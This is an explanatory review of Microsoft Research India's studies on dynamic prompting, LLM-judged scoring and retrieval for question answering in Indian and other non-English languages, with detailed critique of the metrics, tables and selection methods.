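# Sunayana Sitaram and colleagues on dynamic prompting for non-English languages

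## The language gap, the study and how it scored answers

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, can answer questions in dozens of languages, but not equally well. Developers can try to close the gap by training a model further on text in the weaker language, but this takes a great deal of computing, and many languages have little text to train on. They can also leave the model alone and change what goes into it, as Kumar, Balloli and colleagues (2024) did in *Bridging the Gap*. The eight researchers, all at Microsoft Research India and including Sunayana Sitaram, built a system that chooses, for each question, how to phrase the request, how to search for supporting text and which language model to use. "Dynamic prompting" is a convenient name for this, although the system changes more than the prompt.

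A prompt is everything a program sends to a language model in one request: the instruction, the question, any supporting passage and often a few worked examples. The source language is the language in which the user asks the question and expects the answer. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts close in meaning get similar lists, so software can search by meaning. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses this kind of search to find the stored passages closest to the question and adds them to the prompt, so that the language model can use them in its answer.

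### Why models answered worse outside English

The evidence for the gap came largely from an earlier study, *MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023), which tested OpenAI's models of the day on 16 datasets in about 70 languages. Sitaram led that work, according to her staff page at Microsoft, and five of its twelve authors later took part in the study of dynamic prompting. On TyDiQA, a question-answering test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 60.1 out of 100 and GPT-4 scored 71.5. TULRv6, a multilingual model of the previous generation, scored 84.6 after further training on the task (fine-tuning). On IndicQA, a test in Indian languages, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 38.6, the slightly older text-davinci-003 scored 8.45, and MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, scored 47.7. Kumar and colleagues reprint the three TyDiQA scores in their introduction under the heading "Accuracy", but in *MEGA* they are F1 scores,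 which measure word overlap with the reference answer.

Ahuja and colleagues also compared languages, grouping GPT-3.5 Turbo's results by language family and script. It generally did best on Germanic languages and on those written in the Latin alphabet. The gap with the fine-tuned models was also smaller for well-resourced languages in Latin script than for languages with little digital text. There were exceptions to the fine-tuned models' lead, such as XCOPA, a test of commonsense reasoning, where text-davinci-003 scored 83.8 to TULRv6's 82.2 once the team had translated the questions into English.

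Script and resources may matter partly because English dominates the text from which these models learn. English and computer code made up around 40% of the training data even for BLOOM, which was designed to be multilingual. The tokenizer, which cuts text into the short pieces, or tokens, that a model processes, may also contribute. GPT's tokenizer broke words in many non-Latin scripts into far more pieces than a tokenizer made for the language would. Because a prompt has a maximum length in tokens, less text in those scripts fits. With text-davinci-003, whose limit was 4,096 tokens, a passage, a question and a few examples often did not fit, so the team had to cut the passages into chunks and use an embedding model to find the chunk nearest the question. Earlier research had also linked heavy splitting to poorer representations of meaning. Ahuja and colleagues suggested tokenization as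 one possible cause, but they did not run an experiment to separate its effect from that of the shortage of training text.

Some of the failures depended on the prompt. When the team gave GPT-3.5 Turbo worked examples in English and then a test item in Quechua or Haitian Creole, the model often replied that the text was in a language it did not understand. That reply almost disappeared when the examples were in the same language as the test item. The model had some ability in the language that it did not use when the examples were in English. Dynamic prompting starts from observations like this.

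MEGA tested the models of spring 2023, so its percentages cannot be taken to describe the systems of late 2026. The ranking of general and specialised models had already changed by 2024 in *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), which compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3 70B ranked at the top in most of those languages, with models fine-tuned for Indian languages in the middle. The fine-tuned models were mostly small, so the comparison differs from MEGA's. By early 2026, Microsoft's Copilot products supported 52 languages, but support does not mean equal quality. Researchers were still studying the inequality, and Sitaram's publications for 2025 include a PNAS paper on inequalities between languages in how models learn new knowledge. Models are improving, at least in the larger Indian languages, but none of this evidence measures the gap that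 remains.

### The team and its three versions

Sitaram received her doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2015 with a thesis on pronunciation modelling for languages with few resources. At Microsoft Research India, she studies how to evaluate language technology across languages and cultures. Before MEGA, she led the creation of GLUECoS, a 2020 benchmark for text that mixes two languages. Her co-authors on the study are Somnath Kumar, Vaibhav Balloli, Mercy Ranjit, Kabir Ahuja, Kalika Bali, Tanuja Ganu and Akshay Nambi. The byline marks Kumar and Balloli as equal contributors but gives no further breakdown of the work, so it provides no basis for crediting a particular idea to Sitaram.

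The work exists in three versions. *Breaking Language Barriers with a LEAP* appeared in May 2023 as a preprint, a paper that authors post online themselves. Its selection experiments used one language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ten options for each question. The 2024 preprint has a new text and title but shares the same online record, so the 2023 preprint also goes by Kumar, Balloli and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Language Gap*. The 2024 preprint also replaced the selection method and widened the choice to 60 configurations, each combining a language model, an embedding model and a prompt strategy. The last version, Kumar, Balloli and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the Language Gap*, appeared in January 2025 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. It keeps the main result tables of the 2024 preprint, adds a comparison with models fine-tuned for Indian languages, and lowers the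 headline gain from 15–20% to 10–15%.

### Two sets of questions

All three versions use the same two test sets. IndicQA covers 11 Indian languages: Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. Its questions are about Indian culture and history and come with passages from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper lists between 1,517 and 2,017 questions per language, 18,586 in all.

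TyDiQA covers nine languages that differ widely in structure: Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. The team used the Gold-P version, which supplies the passage that contains the answer instead of a whole Wikipedia article, so the model only has to find the answer within a short text. TyDiQA is the smaller of the two sets, and its 6,915 questions are spread unevenly across languages, with 1,314 in Arabic and 180 in Bengali. The other set covers 11 languages. Bengali and Telugu are in both, so the two sets together cover 18 languages.

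Neither TyDiQA nor IndicQA contains the same questions in every language, so comparing scores between languages needs care. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo, with prompts in the source language, scored 0.65 in English on TyDiQA and 0.80 in Swahili. This does not show that the model knew Swahili better than English. With the same prompt strategy, the model scored 0.67 on TyDiQA's Telugu questions but only 0.25 on IndicQA's. The difficulty of the questions and the form of the reference answers evidently affect the score as much as the language does.

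### Counting shared words

F1 is the usual score for tests of this type. Each question has a reference answer, and a program counts the words that the model's answer shares with it. Precision (P) is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference. Recall (R) is the share of the words in the reference that also occur in the model's answer. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

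The F1 score runs from 0, for no shared words, to 1, for identical words. The common English version, SQuAD-F1, does not handle other scripts well, so the team used MLQA-F1, which first strips punctuation in all scripts and free-standing articles (the equivalents of "the" and "a"). In the 2023 preprint, the team reported a discrepancy of roughly 10% between the two scores on their test sets.

MLQA-F1 still counts only exact words, and an example in Marathi makes plain what that leads to. Kumar and colleagues take a question from IndicQA that asks which organisation carried out Chandrayaan-1, India's first mission to the Moon. The reference answer is one word, *isrone*. It consists of ISRO, the abbreviation for the Indian Space Research Organisation, and the ending *-ne*, which marks the doer of an action. These are the answers that the prompt strategies produced:

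| Answer, in Latin letters | Meaning | MLQA-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| isrone kele | ISRO did it | 0.67 |
| isro | ISRO | 0 |
| isaro ne | ISRO, in another spelling and with the ending as a separate word | 0 |
| bharatiya antaral sanshodhan sanstha (isro) | Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) | 0 |
| bharatiya antaral sanshodhan sansthechya | of the Indian Space Research Organisation | 0 |

The first answer has two words, one of which is the reference. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. Every other answer names the right agency but scores 0, including the bare abbreviation, which lacks only the reference's ending. In a Kannada example, the question is who defeated Nepal in a war, and the reference is the word for "English". The answers "British", "by the British" and "the English" all score 0.

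In languages that attach endings to nouns, such as Marathi and Kannada, a correct answer can fail to match the reference answer in more ways than in English. Some of the apparent language gap in scores of this kind therefore probably comes from the scoring method, and how much will vary with the language's grammar.

### A language model as judge

The team's remedy is GPTAnnotator, which uses a GPT model to add correct answers to the reference list. It works in four steps.

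1. For each question, the team collects the answers that the different prompt strategies and models have produced.
2. The judge, a GPT model, receives the passage, the question, the reference answer and one of the collected answers. It returns "yes" for a correct answer, "partial" for one that has part of the right content or contains small errors of grammar or spelling, and "no" for a wrong one.
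3. Every answer with a "yes" joins the original reference on a list of valid answers. Answers with "partial" or "no" stay off it.
4. A program computes the F1 score of every answer again, this time against the whole list. The result is GPTAnnotator-F1.

An answer that received a "yes" is now on the list and scores 1. If the judge accepted all five Marathi answers, they would each score 1.

Scoring usually counts only the closest of several references, so adding references can raise a score but never lower it. This can help even answers the judge rejects. Suppose the judge has accepted "Indian Space Research Organisation" and another strategy produced "Indian Air Force". The judge would presumably reject the second, but it would still earn 0.29 for sharing the word "Indian" with an accepted answer, where the original reference would have given it 0. An answer the judge wrongly rejects still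 gets credit for any word overlap, but one it wrongly accepts gets full marks and becomes a reference for every other answer to that question, so a lenient judge raises scores.

The scoring method has a large effect on the results, including which prompt strategy does best. On IndicQA, with prompts in the source language, GPT-3.5 Turbo averages 0.43 under MLQA-F1 and 0.71 under GPTAnnotator-F1. Kumar and colleagues call this a 28% improvement in accuracy, though both scores are for the same answers. They also conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo perform comparably once the references are richer. But in the table behind that conclusion, the two models have the same average to two decimal places for all five prompt strategies under GPTAnnotator-F1, while under MLQA-F1 they differ on every one. Five matches suggest either an effect of the procedure or an error in the table, and Kumar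 and colleagues don't explain them.

### The human check

To test whether GPTAnnotator comes closer to human judgment, the team drew 100 questions at random from IndicQA in six languages: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Marathi and Tamil. Native speakers from the research group read the passage, the question, the reference answer and a set of answers to score (ten per question in the 2023 preprint). They marked each answer "yes", "no" or "partial". A "yes" counted as 1, a "no" as 0, and a "partial" as either 0.5 or the answer's F1 score against the reference. MLQA-F1 differed from the human scores by 25 points on average (0.25 on the F1 scale) and by 51 at most. GPTAnnotator-F1 cut the difference by 30%.

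That 30% must be a relative reduction, since the average being reduced is only 25 points, so GPTAnnotator-F1 still differed from the human scores by about 17 or 18 points. An error of that size matters less if it is similar for all the options being compared, and there is some evidence that the ranking holds. In the 2023 preprint, GPTAnnotator and the human annotators agreed on the best prompt strategy for each language, while a different strategy often scored highest on MLQA-F1. But the 100 questions covered six languages, or about 17 questions per language, and the researchers give no figure for how far the annotators agreed with one another. They did not check the other five languages of IndicQA or any answers from TyDiQA.

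The sample, the languages and all three figures are the same in 2023, 2024 and 2025, although the models changed. In the 2023 preprint, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. The 2024 preprint added answers from GPT-4 Turbo and from Mixtral, an open model by the French company Mistral. Its main text gives GPT-4 as an example of a judge, but its appendix prints the judge's instructions for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team most likely carried over the 2023 check. If so, the check supports the judge on the 2023 answers, and nobody has tested the judge on the answers behind the later tables.

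### Other evidence on AI judges

Sitaram and Bali had reason to be wary of such judges. Two months before the 2024 preprint, they had published a study of the same question with six co-authors from outside the team.

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, compared AI judges with 20,000 human judgments on three text-generation tasks in eight languages. The AI judges tended to give high scores, which is the fault GPTAnnotator is most at risk of. Hada and colleagues concluded that developers must calibrate AI judges against native speakers, especially for languages with few resources or a non-Latin script.

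In Pariksha, another study Sitaram worked on, Watts and colleagues collected 90,000 human evaluations through Karya, an Indian data company, and had GPT-4 carry out 30,000 evaluations of the same material. Some evaluations compared two answers, and others graded a single answer. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. When choosing between two answers, GPT-4 agreed with people (0.49) almost as much as people agreed with each other (0.54). For single answers its agreement fell to 0.31, against 0.49 among people, and it was particularly low in Bengali and Odia. On questions about local culture it was 0.24.

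GPT-4 also missed grammatical mistakes and made-up facts that people caught. When human annotators found made-up content in both answers of a pair, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people. It also favoured its own answers, ranking itself 1.4 places higher on average than people did.

GPTAnnotator grades answers one at a time, the task on which the judge in Pariksha did worse. Its task is easier in one respect, because it receives a passage and a reference answer, while Pariksha's questions were open-ended. The agreement figures from Pariksha therefore do not apply directly to GPTAnnotator. Self-preference is still a concern where a GPT judge grades answers from both GPT models and Mixtral.

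Unlike the earlier versions, the 2025 paper includes a warning that the quality of GPTAnnotator depends on how well the judging model handles the language in question. The authors advise developers to consult benchmarks or run a small human evaluation first, and not to use the model as a judge if the discrepancies are large. Such a judge will tend to be least reliable in the languages where models answer worst, which are the ones the study set out to help.

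Sitaram's later work gives people a larger role in evaluation. In an early 2026 version of her Microsoft page, she writes that evaluation should reflect "the voices of real users" and describes participatory methods, in which speakers of a language help decide what a test should contain. Samiksha, the successor to Pariksha, has produced a benchmark of more than 20,000 items in 11 languages and 100,000 human evaluations of Indian and global models.

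## Five ways to prompt and four ways to retrieve text

Kumar and colleagues' system can choose only among options prepared in advance. Five of these are prompt strategies, which are fixed ways of putting a question to the language model. All five supply an instruction, the passage, the question and a few worked examples, which the team picked at random once and then reused. Prompts with examples consistently scored higher than prompts without them, so the team reports only the scores with examples. The team also tried two methods that gave inconsistent results and are not among the five: having the language model do its own translating, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in steps before it answers.

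### One question, five routes

The simplest strategy, which the team calls Mono, uses only the language of the question. For the Marathi question about which organisation carried out Chandrayaan-1, the instruction, examples, passage and answer are all in Marathi. This takes one call to the language model and no translation.

With Trans, Microsoft's translation service translates the Marathi text into English, the language model answers in English, and the service translates the answer back into Marathi. The language model still runs only once, but there are now two translation steps.

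Sim uses the same round-trip translation as Trans, but its pivot language resembles the source language and has plenty of digital text. For Marathi, this could be Hindi. Using a related language is meant to preserve features of the original that would be lost in English. Sim has the same drawback as Trans.

The last two strategies merge earlier answers. Agg_Src gives the language model the Marathi answers from Mono, Trans and Sim and asks it for the best answer in Marathi, which takes four calls to the model and four translation steps in total. Agg_Trans merges the three answers in English and then translates the result into Marathi. It also takes four calls, with between five and eight translation steps. Five are enough if the software reuses the English answer from Trans and translates the pivot-language answer straight into English.

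### How the team picked a pivot

The team's rule gives each candidate pivot language a score, and a lower score is better:

score = w × d / c

Here d is the distance between the candidate and the source language. It is the average of their distances in grammar, ancestry and geography, taken from lang2vec, a database of language features. The resource class c runs from 0, for languages with very little digital text such as Gondi, to 5, for English. The weight w is 0.9 for languages in Latin script, because OpenAI's models had done better on those, and 1 for all others. The rule keeps languages of class 3 or above that score at most 0.5.

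Kumar and colleagues do not state the range of the distances, but if it is the usual 0 to 1, the 0.5 cut-off excludes no candidates and the rule only ranks them. The worst possible score is 1 × 1 / 3, or 0.33, for a class 3 language in a non-Latin script at distance 1. That language would need a distance above 1.5 to fail. The ranking also favours English, since a class 4 language in a non-Latin script ranks above English only if its distance from the source language is less than 72% of English's.

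The tables have no Sim score for Tamil, Arabic or Swahili. This is odd because the cut-off excludes nothing, so all three should have had a pivot. Either the team applied another restriction or the scores are missing for an unrelated reason.

Sim, which pivots through a similar language, has the lowest average of the five strategies with both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on both test sets and by both scores. Russian is the only language in which GPT-4 Turbo had a higher MLQA-F1 score pivoting through a similar language than through English, and the difference was one point.

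### The best strategy changes with the score and the questions

These are the averages for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Prompt strategy | IndicQA, MLQA-F1 | IndicQA, GPTAnnotator-F1 | TyDiQA, MLQA-F1 | TyDiQA, GPTAnnotator-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mono (source language) | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Trans (through English) | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Sim (through a similar language) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
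| Agg_Src (merged in the source language) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Agg_Trans (merged in English) | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On IndicQA, Mono scores 15 points higher than Trans, which uses translation, on MLQA-F1, a measure of exact words shared with a single reference answer. But Trans scores 9 points higher on GPTAnnotator-F1, which also accepts answers that a GPT judge has approved.

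This is probably because back-translation changes the wording. The reference answers are stretches of the passage, and a model working in Marathi can copy words directly from it. An answer translated back from English may use different words and lose points on MLQA-F1 even though it is right. This is an inference that Kumar and colleagues did not test.

Wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the source language scores higher on both measures on TyDiQA. Its lead shrinks from 15 points to 10 when the extra answers accepted by the judge are counted.

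Telugu, which is in both test sets, shows how much the questions matter. With GPT-4 Turbo, translation scores 0.36 on IndicQA against 0.25 for the source language, but 0.42 against 0.67 on TyDiQA. The language, model and metric are the same, so a rule such as "always translate Telugu" would be wrong for one of the two sets. The IndicQA figures may contain an error, because the Telugu scores for Mono, Trans and Sim are identical for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the two models' Mono scores differ in every other language except Tamil. The reversal does not depend on these figures, however. Nambi, Balloli and colleagues also found it in the 2023 preprint, *Breaking Language Barriers with a LEAP*, using that year's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Translation scored 0.36 against 0.18 on IndicQA and 0.42 against 0.57 on TyDiQA.

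Merging took four times as many calls and improved results little. Kumar and colleagues report that Agg_Src was the best strategy for GPT-4 Turbo in seven of IndicQA's 11 languages, but it only tied with Mono in six of those and beat it by one point in the seventh, Hindi. On TyDiQA, it averaged two points below Mono.

The choice of language model mattered more. Mixtral, the weakest of the three models in Indian languages, did far better on IndicQA through English. Its MLQA-F1 rose from 0.15 to 0.33 and its GPTAnnotator-F1 from 0.31 to 0.68.

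### Later evidence on translating prompts

Kumar and colleagues translated either the whole prompt or none of it. In *Beyond English*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) tried every combination of English and the source language for the instruction, the passage, the examples and the answer. They covered 35 languages and four tasks, and their datasets included IndicQA. For questions whose answer is a stretch of the passage, scores were generally higher when the passage was in the source language, especially for low-resource languages. The language of the instruction had much less effect on scores.

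In Telugu, their best combination scored 0.53, about three times the score of a prompt entirely in Telugu and 3.5 times that of one entirely in English. This comparison favors the mixed prompts because the researchers picked the best of up to 24 combinations after seeing the scores. The scores also measure word overlap, so part of the advantage of a source-language passage may again come from wording.

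Multiple-choice tests avoid the wording problem because the model only has to pick an option. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) used such tests to compare prompts in the source language, in English and in both. On Belebele, a reading test, translation into English raised the small model Qwen 3-4B's score from 46% to 85% in Urdu and Yoruba, the two languages with the fewest resources in the study. Llama 3.1-8B scored about 44% with either the source-language or the English prompt. Translating only the question was not enough, because the model then had to match an English question to a passage in another language. None of the three kinds of prompt was best for every model and test.

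Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *No One Fits All*, found a clearer pattern by language. On Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge, translation raised DeepSeek-v3.1's accuracy in Yoruba from 39.0% to 61.6% but made almost no difference in Chinese (86.4% without, 86.0% with). On XQuAD, where the answer is again a stretch of the passage, accuracy was 86.7% in the source language and 87.1% with translation. XQuAD covered only four of the study's languages, all well resourced, so this near-tie is weak evidence about languages such as Yoruba.

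In Indian languages, the answer depends on the model as well. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *INDIC QA BENCHMARK*, compared direct answers with a round trip through English, using several smaller open models and no worked examples. These are some of their average F1 scores, out of 100, on questions answered from a passage:

| Model | Hindi, direct | Hindi, through English | Telugu, direct | Telugu, through English |
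|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 34.37 | 19.72 | 23.93 | 17.72 |
| Llama-3 | 41.53 | 30.02 | 13.59 | 25.37 |
| Llama 3.1 | 46.76 | 26.22 | 22.13 | 27.04 |
| Gemma-2 | 44.46 | 43.18 | 34.97 | 39.24 |

Translation helped three of these four models in Telugu and none of them in Hindi. But Singh and colleagues built much of the test by translating English and Hindi datasets into the other languages with IndicTrans2, then used the same program to translate the questions into English. Translating text back into English may partly restore the original wording, which would make translation look better than it would on questions first written in Telugu. Singh and colleagues warn that an error in the first translation can carry through to the final answer.

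The origin of the questions may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. Global-MMLU's questions were originally in English too. When questions are about life in a particular place, translation can remove information that the model needs. In *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of tasks set in particular cultures, accuracy was 36.40% with prompts translated into English, 8.08% lower than with the original wording. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), an experiment on factual questions, similarly found that GPT and Gemini models did better in the original language than in English for every language tested. For a strong model and a well-resourced language, the later evidence gives little reason to translate by default. Translation is easier to justify when the model is weak in the source language and the question does not depend on local wording or context.

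### Retrieval with another company's embedding model

The second part of the study concerns how the language model gets its supporting text. Kumar and colleagues call their method "hybrid" because it can pair a language model from one developer with an embedding model from another. Otherwise it is ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. The same embedding model must process both the stored texts and the question, but the language model receives the closest texts as words, not lists of numbers, so it can work with any embedding model.

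The team compared OpenAI's default at the time, text-embedding-ada-002, with its successor text-embedding-3-large, Facebook's XLM-R XXL and Cohere's embed-multilingual-v3.0. For MIRACL, a test of search in many languages, Kumar and colleagues cite scores of 31.4% for OpenAI's older model, 54.9% for its newer one and 67% for Cohere's.

On the study's own question sets, the differences were much smaller. These are the scores with GPT-4 Turbo:

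| Embedding model | IndicQA, MLQA-F1 | IndicQA, GPTAnnotator-F1 | TyDiQA, MLQA-F1 | TyDiQA, GPTAnnotator-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| XLM-R XXL | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Cohere multilingual v3 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The IndicQA figures are for the best prompt strategy with each embedding model. The TyDiQA figures cannot be averages over all five strategies, although Kumar and colleagues describe them that way. With the default embedding model, the five MLQA-F1 averages have a mean of 0.54, but the table gives 0.64, which is the score for Mono alone.

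Cohere's embedding model gained 7 points on IndicQA by MLQA-F1 but only 2 by GPTAnnotator-F1. The two gains may come from different prompt strategies, because with the default embedding model, prompts in the source language get the best MLQA-F1 score and prompts in English get the best GPTAnnotator-F1 score. A multilingual embedding model can help more with text in Marathi or Telugu than with text already in English. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, Cohere's model added one point by either score, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the language model's weaker writing rather than to the retrieval.

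On TyDiQA, no embedding model beat OpenAI's default. The preprint's main text describes "similar trends" on TyDiQA and IndicQA, but its appendix calls the TyDiQA trend "completely different", which the scores support. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the trends differ mainly because the languages do, but that does not explain the results for Bengali, which is in both sets. With GPT-4 Turbo, Cohere's model had the best MLQA-F1 score for Bengali on IndicQA, while OpenAI's default had the best on TyDiQA.

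### How much retrieval could matter

Neither test set requires much searching. Each question comes with a passage that Nambi and colleagues call "guaranteed to contain the answer". If the software passes the whole passage to the language model, the embedding model has no effect on the answer. It can have an effect if the software cuts the passage into chunks and forwards only the closest ones, or searches the passages of many questions together. Kumar and colleagues do not say which they did, how long the chunks were or how many the language model received.

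They also report no run in which GPT-4 Turbo received the full passage. Without that comparison, Cohere's 7-point gain could be a real improvement on the best simple method, or it could come from recovering text that chunking had removed. OpenAI's newer embedding model scored 23.5 percentage points higher than its predecessor on MIRACL, but with GPT-4 Turbo it did not improve results on either question set. This also suggests these questions are a poor test of search.

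In the 2023 preprint, Nambi and colleagues had reported larger and more uniform benefits. Replacing OpenAI's default embedding model with MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, raised MLQA-F1 on IndicQA by an average of 13%, and replacing it with XLM-R raised MLQA-F1 on TyDiQA by an average of 8%. In the 2024 preprint, however, XLM-R XXL lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on TyDiQA from 0.64 to 0.57. The model versions had changed between the two experiments, but Kumar and colleagues do not discuss why the gain became a loss. A weak result in search is not surprising, because XLM-R was trained to fill in missing words, not to match questions with passages.

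### When the stored texts are in several languages

In IndicQA and TyDiQA, the question and its passage are in the same language. But a company's or government's documents may be in several languages, and an answer in Telugu may depend on a document in English or Hindi. Retrieval then has to work across languages, and later research has found language bias at several stages of the process.

The first search can already favour some languages. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) measures this by translating documents into the question's language and checking how far they move up the ranking. Documents in other languages were generally at a disadvantage, but English ones often did as well as those in the question's language, or better. Many systems then use a reranker, a second model that sorts the first results more carefully. In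 experiments in *All Languages Matter* (2026), rerankers also favoured English and the question's language. With BGE-Reranker, documents in these languages made up around 60% of the candidates.

Language models add their own bias when choosing which document to cite. In *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025), models sometimes cited less relevant documents because they were in a preferred language. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, citation accuracy was highest when the correct document was in the question's language and all the others were in English.

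*Where's Waldo?* (2026) tested whether models cite documents in the question's language because texts in the same language have more similar embeddings. It gave each of three open models a document in the question's language and an English one that contradicted it. A larger similarity advantage for the document in the question's language did not reliably predict that the model would cite it. A better embedding model can therefore bring the right document into the prompt, but the language model may still cite another one because of its language.

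## How the system chooses a configuration for each question

No prompt strategy or embedding model was best for every language and both sets of questions, so the team built software to choose among them for each question. The 2023 and 2024 preprints describe very different ways of doing this.

### The 2023 bandits

In the 2023 preprint, Nambi and colleagues treated the choice as a bandit problem, a name that comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them has to use some plays to find out which machine pays best, and can use the rest to play it. In the study, the machines were ten ways to answer a question with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the reward was the answer's score. The exploration rate was 0.2, which normally means that the software tries a random option in one round out of five and otherwise takes the option with the best record so far. Training ran for 5,000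 rounds and took only minutes because the team had collected the answers beforehand.

The simpler version, a multi-armed bandit, did not use the question as input, so it could only learn which configuration did best overall. It performed about as well as the best single configuration.

A contextual bandit receives some information about each case before it chooses. The team's version worked like this:

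1. The software answered every question with the same default option.
2. It scored that answer and used the score as the context.
3. It chose another option and scored that answer too.
4. It counted the higher of the two scores as its result.

On IndicQA, the contextual bandit scored 0.65, against 0.53 for the best single configuration. When people scored the answers, the figures were 0.79 and 0.66.

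These comparisons are uneven because the bandit had two attempts at each question and the best single configuration had one. Suppose two options each get half the questions right, independently of each other. Either one alone scores 0.50, but the better of the two answers scores 0.75 on average, even if the software picks the second option at random. A poor second choice also can't lower the score, because the default answer still counts. A fairer baseline would be the best fixed pair of options, scored the same way. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the 12- and 13-point gains came from choosing well.

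The method would also be hard to use in practice, because the software needs the reference answer to score the default answer, and a live system doesn't have one. It would have to rely on users' reactions instead.

### Predicting 60 scores

For the 2024 preprint, Kumar and colleagues replaced the bandits with a neural network that predicts scores before any model has answered. The system can choose among three language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral), four embedding models and five prompt strategies, for a total of 60 configurations. The prediction takes four steps.

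1. Llama-2-70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, reads a "task description" and turns it into a list of 8,192 numbers. The authors do not define the task description, but it must include the question, because the predictions are for individual questions.
2. The same model turns each of the 60 configurations into another list of 8,192 numbers.
3. The software attaches a copy of the question's list to each configuration's list. This gives 60 lists of 16,384 numbers, arranged in a 3 × 4 × 5 grid with one cell per configuration.
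4. Convolutional layers reduce the list in each cell to a single number, the predicted F1 score.

Convolutional layers, best known from image processing, typically calculate each cell's output from that cell and its neighbours, using the same weights across the whole grid. This suits photographs, where neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object. In the selector's grid, the neighbours depend on the order in which the team listed the options. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo would sit between GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral only if the team listed them in that order. Kumar and colleagues cite a paper on reconstructing microscope images for these layers. They do not say how many layers they used or how many neighbours each layer takes in, and they report no comparison with a simpler network.

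Because the encoder also processes the configurations, the design could in principle accept new ones. In the 2025 paper, Kumar and colleagues write that it can adapt to new language models, embedding models and prompt strategies "as they emerge". Their adaptation tests use new languages and a new set of questions, but no new configurations.

### Learning offline and online

The team used 60% of each question set for offline training, 20% for online adaptation and 20% for testing. In offline training, the software has the score of every configuration for every question. In online adaptation, it tries one configuration per question and receives only that configuration's score.

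Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a measure of error, the loss. With ŷ for a predicted score and y for the actual one, the losses for one question are:

offline loss = average of (ŷ − y)² over all 60 configurations

online loss = (ŷ − y)² for the configuration tried

For example, if three configurations have predicted scores of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.40 and actual scores of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.40, the offline loss is (0.08² + 0.25² + 0²) / 3, or about 0.023. If the online system tries only the second configuration, its loss is 0.25², or about 0.063, and it gets no information about the other two. Correcting that prediction can still shift the others, because they all come from the same weights. Kumar and colleagues write that the update leaves the other entries unaffected, which is true of the loss but not necessarily of the predictions.

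The rule for choosing a configuration also changes. Offline, the software takes the highest prediction, here 0.62. Online, it draws a configuration at random, with probabilities from the softmax function:

probability of a configuration = e^ŷ / (sum of e^ŷ over all configurations)

For the three predictions, this gives about 37%, 34% and 29%, compared with 33% each for a purely random choice. Some randomness is useful in a system that learns as it goes, because it gets no scores for configurations it never tries. But F1 only ranges from 0 to 1, so softmax barely separates good configurations from bad ones. Even if the network predicted 1 for one configuration and 0 for the other 59, the software would choose the best one only 4.4% of the time.

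The usual remedy is to divide the predictions by a small number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.05 would turn the three probabilities into 79%, 20% and 1%. Kumar and colleagues write that sampling allows control over randomness, but they mention no temperature or other rescaling. Without rescaling, a live system would choose configurations almost at random. This would not show up in the published online results, because they are for the highest-ranked configurations.

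The online experiment also differs from live use in its feedback. In the 2025 paper, Kumar and colleagues explain that they used the reference answers because real-time user feedback is difficult to collect. They also trained for ten passes over the online questions. If the software drew a new configuration on each pass, it could have received up to ten scores for the same question, while a real user would normally ask it once.

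### What the selector costs

Offline training needs an answer from every configuration to every training question. For IndicQA, 60% of the 18,586 questions is about 11,150. If the team used all of these, it needed about 669,000 scored answers. Two of the five strategies merge the answers from the other three, so the number of language model calls depends on whether the software reused those answers. It would need about 669,000 calls if it did, and about 1.47 million if it generated them again each time. Training on GPTAnnotator-F1 also requires running the judge.

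Kumar and colleagues point out that the training has to happen only once for a given set of configurations and that different applications can share the result. But adding a new language model to the grid would create 20 more configurations and require another 223,000 answers to the IndicQA training questions.

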